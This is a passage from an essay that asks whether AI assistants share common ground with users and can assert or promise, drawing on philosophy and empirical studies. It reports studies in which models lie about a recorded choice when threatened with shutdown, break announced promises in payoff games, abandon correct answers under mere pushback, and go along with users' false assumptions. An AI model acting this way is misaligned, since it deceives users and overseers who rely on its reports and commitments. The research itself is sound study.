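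Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a 1960s program that played a psychotherapist called DOCTOR. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. He took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory argues that if the secretary had believed the program was a person, she would also have believed that she was one of the first people to meet a new form of life, and might have worried about switching it off at night. More likely, she was like a theatregoer who cries at a character's death, and she wanted privacy. Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt* summarises a similar argument about today's users, who may be deeply attached to a chatbot and still wipe its memory without moral hesitation.

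This is better evidence about moral status than about knowledge. Someone could wipe an assistant's memory without qualms because they think it can't suffer, and still sincerely believe that it knows which dates the venue has free.

Make-believe can also convey facts. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines Italy as a boot and learns where Crotone is. Walton calls this *prop-oriented* make-believe, because the players use the game to learn about the real world. Mallory applies the idea to chatbots and pocket calculators. We "ask" a calculator for a sum and "trust" its answer, which is sensible because its outputs reliably match arithmetic. Similarly, "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false on Mallory's account, but the listener learns something true about the film from it. One explanation Mallory considers, from Semeijn, is that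 each fiction has its own workspace of common ground, from which people export claims into the official common ground.

On this view, the launch date would belong to the workspace of a game in which the user and a fictional colleague have agreed on the 12th. The user can challenge the colleague within the game. We can infer that outside the game, only people share common ground. If the user tells a co-worker that "the assistant says the venue is free" and the co-worker accepts this, they both now take it for granted that the venue is free. The co-worker can challenge the user, who took the claim outside the game.

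Stalnaker remarks that common belief may be "a pretense – even a mutually recognized pretense". A mutually recognised pretence needs two participants, like Alice and Bob when both knowingly call the Perrier a martini. If the assistant is only a prop, like a doll that a child pretends is a baby, then only the user is pretending and Stalnaker's remark doesn't apply. The remark could apply to two people who share a thread, if both treat "Understood" as a colleague's reply and each knows that the other is pretending. A model that could recognise the pretence might be the second participant, but it would then be more than a prop.

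The account also has trouble with users who aren't pretending. Mallory concedes that someone who argues with a Twitter bot, taking it for a person, is simply mistaken. The user planning the launch knows the assistant is software but may sincerely believe that it has checked the venue. *Chatbot apologies* notes that Mallory's account doesn't require self-conscious pretending. This explains why users don't feel as if they are playing a game, but it makes pretence harder to tell apart from belief. Mallory distinguishes the two by how they connect with a person's other attitudes and actions. By that standard, a user who pays a deposit after reading "I have checked that the venue is free" believes the venue is free.

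A fictionalist can accept this and say that the user pretends only that somebody *told* them so, just as we believe a calculator's result while pretending that it answered us. This is a good reply for the claim that the venue is free, but it is less convincing for "I have checked", because the user relies on a real check having taken place.

The reminder is an even harder case. Krueger and Roberts (2024), in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, also defend fictionalism and examine what people imagine artificial agents doing when nobody is looking at them. A user might imagine the assistant keeping the launch in mind all week. This could be a harmless part of the game, but if the user puts away their diary because of it, the game has real consequences. Fisher, in *Fictionalism about Agentic AI*, argues that AI agents are accountable only within a fiction, and that developers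 and deployers should make the fiction clear to users. This recommendation suggests that some users don't already understand it.

*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) disputes Mallory's starting point by defending the view that chatbot outputs are meaningful. It suggests that questions about the language can be separated from questions about the system that produces it. If "The venue is free" has its ordinary meaning even without a speaker, the user needs to pretend only that someone is asserting it, not that it means something. This makes the pretence smaller but leaves most of Mallory's account in place.

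Williams and Bayne object to the comparison with calculators. For Mallory, a chatbot is only a more convincing prop, just as a modern video-game character is more convincing than Pac-Man. Williams and Bayne think chatbots are closer to human speakers in substance as well as in appearance, and that a theory should account for this.

### How children come to assert

Ask a toddler what she did today and she may answer "zoo!" An adult who knows the background can work out that she went to the zoo, but it isn't clear that she has asserted it. Williams and Bayne compare this to learning to walk. A child who can take a few hesitant steps is no longer just a crawler, though perhaps not yet a walker. They use *proto-assertion* for speech that has only some of the features of assertion, or has them only in part. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

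1. The abilities that assertion requires come in degrees, and children acquire them bit by bit.
2. So there is a stage between being unable to assert and being fully able to.
3. The usual objections to chatbot assertion show that chatbots have these abilities only in part. They don't show that chatbots lack them altogether.
4. So chatbots are proto-asserters.

Most of the dispute is about the third step. Williams and Bayne start with understanding. A blind person can partly grasp the word "red" from how it connects with other words, and a model may grasp many words in a similar way. Leading systems also process images and sound, so the objection that they know only text is now much weaker.

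On belief, Williams and Bayne cite an experiment by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark on two models from Meta's LLaMA family. As in the role-play experiments, the models' internal activity tracked whether a statement was true. When Marks and Tegmark altered that activity, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. Another group found internal states that represent a task, such as translating into Spanish, and could start or interrupt the task by changing those states. Williams and Bayne suggest that such states play part of the role of intentions.

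Williams and Bayne's case is weakest on reasoning about other minds. The studies available in 2024 suggested that models did this unreliably, though models have since changed a great deal. Williams and Bayne reply that children under three may also lack the ability, and that proto-assertion may need only some sensitivity to what the audience knows and needs to know. They also suggest that models may implicitly encode the norms of assertion, and they treat chatbots' partial success in meeting Butlin and Viebahn's conditions for sanction as further evidence of proto-assertion.

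They think it plausible that toddlers are closer than chatbots to full assertion, even though a chatbot may understand many words better than a young child does.

Green and Michel doubt that there can be partial speech acts, because they regard promising and asserting as "qualitative rather than quantitative notions". Williams and Bayne have a good answer about abilities, which children plainly acquire gradually. But the acts those abilities make possible need not come in degrees. People mature gradually, yet a signature on a contract either binds them or it doesn't. This matters most for the reminder, since a partial ability to promise doesn't give the user a partial claim to be reminded.

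If Williams and Bayne are right, the user can plausibly have a limited sort of common ground with the assistant itself, without involving a company or a fictional character. The assistant meets some of Stalnaker's conditions, and meets them better for some propositions than for others. Calling the launch date "partly" common ground would be misleading, because his definition doesn't come in degrees. But the date is a good candidate for a proposition on which the assistant does better, because the user can challenge the assistant about it and have the plan corrected. Still, the user may have to do most of the checking that the two still accept the same things, just as the adult does most of the interpreting when a child says "zoo!"

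### When the verdict depends on the theory

Leighton argues that "Do models really speak?" has no single answer, because theories of meaning set different conditions. Followers of Grice require communicative intentions. Other theorists require causal links between words and things, or internal states whose biological function is to track the environment. Leighton proposes to start from what the theories have in common. People use language to coordinate by responding to what others say, repairing misunderstandings and correcting errors. Models do these things too. In one of Leighton's examples, a user asks what Paris is known for, hears about the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, and explains that they meant Paris, Texas. The model apologises and describes the Texan town's replica Eiffel Tower. We can explain how this exchange succeeds without deciding whether the model has intentions, but we may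 need a richer theory to explain moral accountability.

A demanding theory can lead to a very different conclusion. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, applies Jürgen Habermas's theory that people who communicate claim that what they say is true, appropriate and sincere. These claims depend on the speaker's relations to the natural world, to other people and to an inner life. Monti finds that models lack all three relations, and concludes that they give communicative performances but are not communicative agents.

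Leighton distinguishes *norm-sensitive* systems, which follow norms and adjust when they break them, from *norm-responsible* agents, which also recognise that the norms bind them. When a user tells a model that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney, the model apologises and corrects itself, but it may repeat the mistake in a new conversation. Leighton therefore counts models as norm-sensitive only. Their outputs are "commitment-apt", meaning they can function as commitments in a conversation, but the commitments belong to people. Developers answer for how they trained the model, deployers for where they use it, and users for how far they rely on it.

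This suggests two answers about common ground, depending on why we ask. We can explain how the plan stays consistent by saying that the user and the assistant both treat the 12th as the date, and that the user may challenge the assistant to repair the plan. To decide who is responsible for a wasted deposit, we have to look at what the user and the people behind the assistant owe each other.

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, takes a more sceptical view. Like Brandom, Sambrotta distinguishes following a rule from merely behaving as the rule requires, and argues that models reproduce statistical patterns that match the rules of good reasoning without being bound by those rules. Sambrotta calls a model's apparent assertion a *degenerate speech act*, because it has the form of an assertion but no agent who could take on the commitment that gives an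 assertion its force. Sambrotta rejects the proxy view because there is usually no clear principal, and rejects proto-assertion because models respond to different norms, which concern what words tend to occur together. Sambrotta keeps make-believe as an explanation of why the outputs seem so much like assertions.

If "Understood" is a degenerate speech act, it creates no common ground between the user and the assistant. The user can still share the date with co-workers and challenge them about it, but has no one in the thread to hold to it.

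Leighton and Sambrotta both accept that models give reasons and withdraw claims when challenged, and both deny that models own any commitments. They disagree about whether this amounts to taking part in the practice. Leighton predicts this kind of disagreement, but it is also a problem for the proposed common starting point, a neutral core that leaves responsibility out. For Sambrotta, correcting someone means treating them as answerable for what they said, so correction can't be part of that core.

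Sambrotta's own argument relies too heavily on how models learn. A system that learns from statistics to predict text can still become sensitive to reasons. If the user moves the launch to the 19th and the assistant changes only those parts of the plan that depended on the 12th, it is tracking what follows from what, as well as which words go together. This counts against the claim that the assistant responds only to norms about words, though it doesn't show that the assistant is bound by anything.

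### Four verdicts on the launch

The verdicts in this table are inferences from the four views.

| View | "Understood" (the 12th) | "I have checked that the venue is free" | "I will remind you next week" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy speech | Agreed with the operator, if it authorised this | The operator answers for it, if it endorsed such statements | The operator's promise, on the same condition |
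| Make-believe | Agreed with a fictional character | Useful only if the software really checked | Useful only if the software sends a reminder |
| Proto-assertion | The assistant meets many of the conditions | Partly an assertion, which the assistant can explain or correct | Doubtful, since a promise either binds or doesn't |
| Depends on the framework | Shared for the purpose of planning | Works as a claim, but people answer for it | Works as a promise in the thread, but people must keep it |

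The user can apply different views to the three sentences. Proto-assertion suits the date best, because the assistant can correct the plan immediately. The proxy view suits the reminder better, since a company lasts beyond the thread and can build software that sends one. The report about the venue may call for both views, because the assistant can show its evidence and an operator that has endorsed the answer can remedy an error. If nobody has authorised a general-purpose assistant to speak about the venue, the user can rely only on the evidence.

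## Whether a model holds to what it has said

Whichever of these views is right, an assistant that put the launch on the 12th in one message and on the 15th in the next, for no reason, would have no common ground with the user about the date. But each view requires a different kind of consistency. A belief should stay the same across wordings and threads, so a model that believes Canberra is the capital of Australia should say so however anyone asks. Acceptance only has to last as long as its purpose, so the assistant need not plan around the 12th in an unrelated thread. A commitment lasts until the speaker fulfils it or openly takes it back.

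Researchers have tested models by repeating questions, challenging answers, asking models to make a secret choice, and comparing what models say they will do with what they then do. Some of the best-known results come from models that are two or three years old, and newer experiments suggest different explanations for those results.

### Asking again

Most assistants generate text with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers in two threads. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) gave three models profiles of survey respondents and had each model predict each person's answers ten times. Agreement among a model's repeated predictions was scored on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.97 or higher on both survey items, while GPT-5.4-mini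 scored 0.60 on one and 0.77 on the other. This is the easiest test of consistency, because the wording never changed and the researchers kept the randomness low.

Models are less consistent when a question is reworded. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions in their original wording and in five paraphrases. On average, a model gave the same answer to all six versions for about 70–85% of the questions. For the rest, it gave two, three or all four of the possible answers. Current models may do better, but the near-perfect scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 aren't evidence of that, because that model wasn't tested on rewordings.

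An overall rate doesn't show whether a model believes any particular statement. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) measures firmness one statement at a time. When a model gives a statement *P* a high probability, the researchers use the network's internal activity to estimate Pr(*P* | *x*), the probability of *P* given *x*, for each other statement *x* that the model doesn't reject. The *graded stability* of *P* is the share of those statements for which Pr(*P* | *x*) stays above the threshold for belief.

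The researchers tested 12 models, with 3 billion to 72 billion weights, on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Statements to which a model assigned the same probability could still differ in stability. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, the model's judgments of the less stable statements also changed more when the researchers repeatedly challenged them in conversation. An interpretationist could use such a measure to say that a model believes some things firmly and others barely.

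The launch date is different, because a new thread contains no date to be consistent with unless the product has stored one. Consistency across threads is therefore mainly evidence about what the assistant believes. An assistant could be consistent across threads and still lose track of the launch date, the 12th, halfway through a plan.

### Pushback and evidence

Suppose the assistant has read the booking confirmation and tells the user that their venue booking is for the 19th. The user replies, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" This adds no information about the booking, so the assistant should check the confirmation again and repeat its answer. If the user uploads a newer confirmation that gives the 12th, the assistant should change its answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) uses the term *unsupported yielding* for dropping a correct answer under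 mere pressure, and *rational updating* for correcting a wrong one based on evidence.

Deferring to the user is sometimes right. If the user writes "the launch is on the 19th now", the assistant should change the plan without asking for evidence, because the user decides the date. Tests of pushback use questions that have a correct answer, so they provide evidence about belief and commitment but little about acceptance.

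Chat models did badly in early tests of whether they hold to a correct answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) sums up studies from 2023 and 2024 in which researchers asked "Are you sure?" after a model answered correctly. The models abandoned their answers on 10% to 80% of items, depending on the model and the wording of the challenge. Naming a wrong alternative usually moved models more than doubt alone, and repeating the challenge over many turns overturned more answers. Even among small, older models, the differences are large. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested each model only on questions it could answer reliably. Pushback without any content flipped 38.6% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers, 10.7% of Mistral 7B's and 0.8% of Gemma 2 9B's.

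We can't infer from these figures how often the assistants of late 2026 give in, and newer work also questions what such figures measure. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that a model's response to pushback depends heavily on how long a reply it may write. When the model can't finish reasoning, caving in and correcting itself look like one tendency to change the answer, and suppressing one suppresses the other. With enough room to reason, the two become distinct, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. Counting only the correct answers that a model drops is therefore misleading. Suppose a model gets 80 questions out of 100 right, and pushback makes it drop 5% of its right answers and repair 30% of its wrong ones. It loses four right answers and gains six, a net improvement of two.

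*Not One Belief* (2026) reports a less favourable result for question answering in conversation. Empty challenges made models give up correct answers, while neither challenges nor asking again corrected wrong ones. The two findings may be compatible, because a model can find a slip in a calculation by going through it again, but thinking longer won't supply a fact it never learned.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats models' tendency to yield to users as a side effect of a useful ability, revising answers when new information enters the context window. On this account, models give too much weight to a user's bare assertion. This fits another of the paper's results: when a claim from an apparently reliable source contradicted the user's stated belief, models more often sided with the source. The account also implies that a model trained to resist its users might resist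 good evidence too. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* found this kind of damage when researchers applied training and steering methods against yielding to four open-weight models.

To someone tracking a speaker's commitments, the reason for a change matters more than the change. Assertion requires speakers to withdraw a claim when new evidence counts against it, but a speaker who does so because the listener sounded doubtful was hardly committed to the claim. If the assistant writes "You're right, I apologise" and gives no reason, the user can't tell whether it found a mistake or gave in.

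### Thinking of a number

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argued in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a dialogue agent asked to think of the object never commits to one. In their account, all the objects that fit its answers so far remain possible, in a *superposition*, and each new answer rules some out. By analogy, they argued that a dialogue agent also maintains a set of possible characters without settling on one.

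Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, turned the idea into a measurement. They told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10. In separate copies of the conversation they then asked whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times for each number. If a model has chosen a number before the question arrives, exactly one of the ten questions deserves a yes, so the probabilities have to add up to one:

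P(yes | 1) + P(yes | 2) + … + P(yes | 10) = 1

For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05, which means they denied almost every number. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, but this is weak evidence that it had chosen a number, since separate guesses can also add up to about one by chance. When it had only three numbers to choose from, its total was 2.18, so it must often have said yes to more than one of them.

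When models did say yes, they favoured seven. People also favoured seven in older psychology experiments, although those experiments weren't designed to match this one. The resemblance is limited to this preference. A person who picks seven out of habit has still picked it, and can answer the next question based on that choice.

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models after each turn of a game which of ten items they had selected. They asked in a separate copy of the conversation so that the game could continue uninterrupted. GPT-4o's answer changed in 43% of turns when the items were numbers and in 23% when they were other things. Most of the models tested changed their answer at least once in every game. Luo and colleagues concluded that models' hidden goals drift.

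Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gives a simpler explanation, that the model never made a choice it could drift from. Shkolnikov told two newer models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". After that reply, every run has the same transcript, so the network is in the same state and cannot have chosen 3 in one run and 8 in another. When Shkolnikov then asked for the choice, the answers were spread across all ten options, which suggests that the network had not settled on the same option in every run either.

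In another version, the context window included a sentence stating that the model's secret choice was number 8. Both models then gave that option a probability of about 99.9%, and the drift fell almost to zero. When Shkolnikov let a model pick an option at random and wrote the pick into the transcript, the model kept to its own pick in about 99% of cases.

Both of these models held almost perfectly to what was written in the transcript, which supports the view that a model can accept a premise. The launch date is in the transcript too, so the assistant doesn't have to retain it in any other way. However, a long plan with many dependent dates is a harder task than recalling one of ten options. The result is also some evidence against the view that the assistant is a mind that keeps unspoken thoughts from one message to the next.

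### Why the transcript isn't enough

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, offer a proof that an agent with nothing but the visible conversation can't keep a secret properly. Let *H* be the conversation so far and *x* the user's next question:

1. The agent draws its reply from a distribution that depends only on *H* and *x*.
2. As long as the conversation hasn't given the secret away, at least two words, *s* and *s*′, fit *H*.
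3. The user can ask a question *x* that requires one reply if the secret is *s* and a different reply if it is *s*′.
4. The agent's distribution is the same in both cases, so it can't guarantee the right reply in both.

The proof assumes that the secret could have been either word. A model that chose "jazz" in every game could play perfectly from the transcript alone, because its weights would supply the same word each time. It could even vary the word between games by working it out again from the user's opening message whenever it was needed. The spread of answers in Shkolnikov's experiment suggests that real models don't play this way.

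Baldelli and colleagues also tested four models from the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 families, with 50 games for each set-up. After four turns, they copied the conversation. In one copy they asked the model for its secret word, and in the others they asked whether the secret was a particular word, using five words that fitted the game so far. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the rest. In ordinary chat, the models passed in only 2–12% of the Hangman games. They did little better, at 2–26%, when playing a patient with a hidden illness for a medical student to diagnose.

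An ordinary user can run into the same problem. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) reports five games played against ChatGPT's voice mode on 26 November 2026. The assistant had to think of a five-digit number and, after each guess, tell the player how many digits were right and in the right place, and how many were right but misplaced. It claimed each time to have picked a number, but in every game its answers became contradictory between the fourth and seventh guesses. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possibility, but when the player guessed that number, the assistant replied that two digits were right.

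At the end of four of the five games, the assistant named a number that contradicted most of its own answers. In the fifth, it said it had forgotten. Kocakir and Ugurdag call the task trivial for a person, though they didn't test any people. Five games with one voice product can't show how a text model that keeps its reasoning would do.

Their simulations show that even perfect consistency doesn't establish that a commitment was there from the start. One simulated host had no secret number and answered each guess as if a number picked at random from those still possible were the right one. This host never contradicted itself, and its games against a simulated player lasted 5.92 guesses on average, exactly as long as games with an honest host. The player can't tell the two apart from how the games go. A dishonest host that always gave the answer leaving the most numbers open was also perfectly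 consistent, but its games lasted 8.37 guesses on average.

In Kocakir and Ugurdag's remedy, a server, instead of the model, picks the secret number and publishes a code derived from it, which the player can check at the end. Ordinary software scores the guesses, and the model reads out the results. This gives the player good reason to trust the game, but the server is what fixes the number and keeps it. Similarly, if a model promised to send a reminder, a calendar program, if there is one, would send it.

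### Reasoning that the user doesn't see

Many models now write out reasoning before they answer, and the user sees at most a summary of it. A model can write "my word is jazz" in this reasoning and have a secret for as long as the text stays in its context window. Anthropic keeps reasoning from earlier turns in context by default for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and their successors, and for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but removes it for older Opus and Sonnet models and for every Haiku model.

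OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the time of GPT-5.5, describes conversations in which messages carry over from step to step but reasoning doesn't. A later OpenAI guide lets developers give a model its reasoning from all earlier turns, if the model supports this. Google's *Thought signatures* describes encrypted records of Gemini's reasoning, which a developer's software passes back so that the model can continue its earlier reasoning. Users of a finished product usually can't tell which arrangement applies.

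In Baldelli and colleagues' experiments, models that had passed in at most 12% of Hangman games passed in 82–98% when their reasoning was kept. A short private note did about as well with roughly a tenth of the text, provided a fixed program made the model update it at every turn. Private storage didn't always help. Qwen3 32B passed no more than 20% of the diagnosis games under any arrangement, partly because it tended to give away the illness.

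An assistant can keep track of most of what a user wants it to without retaining its earlier reasoning. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports that for Qwen agents in a chat format, producing reasoning at each turn mattered more than retaining it. Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,300 characters of new reasoning per turn without its earlier reasoning, compared with 3,600 with it, apparently because it could work out the current state again. An assistant can likewise work out a rehearsal date again from the launch date, but it can't reconstruct a choice that it never wrote down.

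A model may deny a choice it has recorded in writing. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) made three models record their chosen object at every turn of a twenty-questions game, then asked about each remaining candidate in a separate copy of the game. In neutral games, no model denied all the candidates. When the instructions said that losing would mean immediate shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Flash denied them all in 26.7% of games and Qwen3 235B in 42%, while GPT-4o still never did. All three are older models, and newer ones might behave differently. The result still separates acceptance from commitment, which the launch example does not distinguish. A model can have a fact in its context and not state it when the situation gives it a reason not to, which is a failure of commitment even if its acceptance of the fact is steady.

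### Announcements and acts

Games with payoffs test whether models do what they said they would do. In the Diner's Dilemma, for example, a group splits the bill equally, so each diner is tempted to order the expensive dish and let the others share its cost. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played six such games. Each model saw what every player had announced and then chose its move in private. Overall, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases, and most of the time their reasoning showed no sign that they knew they were breaking a promise.

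The experimenters wrote those announcements themselves and assigned them to the models so that every model would face the same situations. This makes the comparison between models fair, but it weakens the result as evidence about promises. A person who received a card saying "you have announced that you will order the cheap dish" might not feel bound by it either.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, removed this problem by letting the models speak for themselves. Five copies of a model played ten rounds together. In each round, every copy first wrote a private plan, then made a public announcement, and finally chose its move after seeing what the others had announced. How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game:

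| Model | A game in which it often broke its word | A game in which it seldom did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Diner's Dilemma, 96.7% | Weakest Link, 15.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Volunteer's Dilemma, 61.9% | Weakest Link, 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | El Farol Bar, 98.6% | Tragedy of the Commons, 10.2% |

No single rate of promise-keeping would describe any of these models. In Weakest Link, the lowest effort by any member limits what the whole group earns, so a player gains little by misleading the others. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, everybody loses unless someone accepts a smaller payoff, and a player can avoid doing so by getting others to volunteer.

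In the conditions where models broke their announcements most often, the private plan had already described the departure from the announcement more than 90% of the time. The plan is generated text and need not reveal what drives the model's behaviour, but it predicted the move much better than the announcement did. An observer who reads both could say that the model has a steady intention but is not steadily committed to what it announces. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where it had planned only 4.5% of its departures.

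A model can help the group by breaking its word. Llama 4 Maverick broke its word in 98.4% of cases in the Diner's Dilemma by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, which left the whole group better off. Models can also change with experience. Every copy of Claude Opus 4.6 broke its word in the first round of the same game, but only 6% did in the second, and the rate then stayed between 12% and 28%.

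The games don't penalize false announcements, and some reward them. The results show that a model's "I will" can be a poor guide to its next move when keeping its word would leave it worse off in the game. They can't show that models are less reliable than people, because neither study had people play by the same rules. The finding matters for the commitment view, on which the user is entitled to act on what the assistant has announced.

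When Shi and colleagues mixed different models in one group, some treated announcements as binding and others treated them as mere talk. The resulting gaps in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. In Geurts's terms, the players did not share an understanding of when one had committed to another. Similarly, a user who reads "I will remind you next week" and so doesn't make a note in their diary may be relying on a commitment that the model does not treat as binding.

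The user has one advantage over the players in these games, because the assistant gains nothing by not sending the reminder. But each model in the games chose its move soon after its announcement, while the announcement was still in its context window. The reminder is due a week later, when there may be no model running with the promise in its context window. So even Claude Opus 4.6, which kept its word in all 1,000 of its moves in Weakest Link, could fail to send it.

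## Whether a model tracks what its partner takes for granted

An assistant that plans a launch around Friday the 12th meets only the first clause of Stalnaker's definition, which requires it to accept the date. The other clauses require beliefs about the partner, as do accounts of mutual belief that stop at the third level.

In the launch example such beliefs look easy to form, because the sentence that gives the date also shows that the user accepts it. They are harder to form when one party knows something the other doesn't. Suppose the assistant looks up the venue's halls and finds three, but mentions only two in its reply. The user writes, "Book the largest one." The third hall is the largest, but the user can't mean that one because they have never heard of it. To book the right hall, the assistant has to set aside what it knows about the third, and people don't always manage to set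 aside such knowledge either.

### The candle that only one person can see

In *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000) sat each participant across from a "director", with an upright grid of objects between them. The director couldn't see into some of the slots. In one arrangement, the participant saw three candles, but the director saw only the two larger ones. When the director asked for "the small candle", he meant the smaller of the two he could see.

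In 23% of such trials, participants reached for the object that the director couldn't see, and in 17% they moved it. Eye tracking showed that, on average, they looked at the hidden object before the right one. They also took about 1.4 seconds longer to settle on the right object than when the hidden slot held something irrelevant. In a second experiment, 40 new participants put the objects into the hidden slots themselves but still reached for them 20% of the time.

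Keysar and colleagues conclude that listeners sometimes interpret words from their own point of view and then use common ground to correct the mistake. *Limits on theory of mind use in adults* (Keysar, Lin and Barr, 2003) argues that even adults don't reliably use their understanding of other minds to interpret what others do. But the director followed a script. *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* compares scripted with unscripted directors and argues that the scripted requests were less informative than a cooperative speaker's would be. A listener who expects helpful descriptions may therefore have good reason to consider the hidden candle. Under either explanation, a fair test can't require a model to be right every time.

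### Models and the hidden block

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, gave nine leading models a version of this task with pictures of coloured blocks. The models were right 71.3% of the time when asked which blocks the director could see, but only 12.0% of the time when asked which block to move at the director's request. In 77.8% of those requests, they chose the block hidden from the director. Seven of the nine never chose the right block, while Gemini 3.0 Pro always did. The models had to give these answers without reasoning first, and several did much better when they could reason.

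Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, show that asking a model what the director sees can cause it to choose an object the director can't see. Such errors are therefore not reliable evidence that models know what the director sees but don't use it. The researchers gave models 160 scenes in which the largest block was hidden from the director, who said "move the largest block". Without any other question, five of six GPT models chose the hidden block in at most 7% of replies. When the prompt first asked which blocks the director could see, all six chose it more often, by between 12 and 88 percentage points. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the same kind of question had made correct moves more common.

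In their reasoning, the models often described the director's view and then treated "which number will you move?" as a question about their own view, which may explain why they chose the wrong block. When the prompt instead asked which block the director *meant*, the extra question made little difference. When the prompt stated that the director didn't know about the hidden block and wasn't referring to it, fewer than 1% of replies described the director's view correctly but chose the wrong block. Keysar's participants had similar help, since they had swapped roles with the director during practice and could tell that only objects visible to both were part of the game.

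GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the experiment, chose the hidden block in only 2 of 800 replies, even with the question that misled the others. So the best current models can set aside what only they can see, at least in a simple scene, while the choices of several cheaper models depend heavily on wording.

### Working out that something is shared

In these scenes the picture shows what the director can see, but in conversation people often have to work out what a partner knows. *Beneath the Surface* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026) tested whether models can do this with a game based on *Dixit*. One of four players secretly picks a picture card and gives a clue to it, and scores only if some of the others identify the card and some don't. The models' clues tended to be too obvious. In ordinary games, all the other players solved about 75% of GPT-5's clues and 59% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

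Ahuja and colleagues gave two copies of a model the same set of stories and told each copy which other player had them. This common ground helped the stronger models, which gave 30–50% fewer clues that everyone could solve. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a card with a turkey on it and alluded to a Thanksgiving dinner in one of the stories, and only its partner recognised the card.

In another version, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had the same stories, but the researchers didn't always tell them so. The players could remember the last three rounds, which gave them a chance to notice. The researchers searched each model's written reasoning for signs of awareness that another player had the stories.

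| Model | Told that the stories were shared? | Clues that used a story | Awareness that they were shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 83.0% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 92.7% | 90.9% |
| GPT-5 | No | 20.3% | 10.2% |

Without the information, the two models were in the position of Fred and Barney after Betty's separate emails. They had the same stories, but neither showed much sign of realising it. GPT-5 mostly stopped using the stories. Gemini kept using them, and its average clue score rose slightly, from 5.4 to 6.0. Ahuja and colleagues think the stories influenced Gemini's clues just because they were in its context window. If so, its clues reached the right partner without any belief about what that partner knew, and anyone looking only at the scores would have credited Gemini with common ground.

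No people played this version, so it isn't clear how quickly a person would have noticed. The models are also about a year old. Still, the large contrast suggests that using common ground and inferring that it exists are separate abilities.

### Assumptions inside a question

A partner's wording often shows what they take for granted. Someone who asks whether voters *resented the fact* that a party opposes border controls assumes that the party does oppose them. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* put 882 German questions like this to three models, three times each. Every question contained a false assumption about a German party's position. GPT-4o went along with the assumption in 41.4% of its replies and rejected it in 38.1%. Mistral 7B went along with it in 64.1% and rejected it in 10.4%, and Llama 3 8B went along with it in 31.3% and rejected it in 20.7%. The remaining replies were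 too vague to classify.

Ignorance explains only part of this. The researchers also asked six direct questions about each position. Even when GPT-4o answered all six correctly, it rejected the false assumption every time in only 53% of cases. It may have been avoiding disagreement, much as people do to spare each other embarrassment. It was also right more often when the correct answer to a direct question was yes (89.5%) than when it was no (63.6%). A model that is reluctant to contradict the user may still have registered the user's assumption, so these failures are partly due to a lack of candour.

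Newer models still leave many false assumptions unchallenged. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) found that models that reason before answering were 2–11% more accurate than other models on questions about health, science and general knowledge, but failed to challenge 26–42% of the false assumptions.

*Don't \`Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that methods for catching false assumptions consistently made models worse at questions whose assumptions were true, because the fact-checking step often rejected whatever it couldn't verify. An assistant with such a step might question the launch date only because it had no record of it, even though the user decides the date.

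### Asking, acknowledging and repairing

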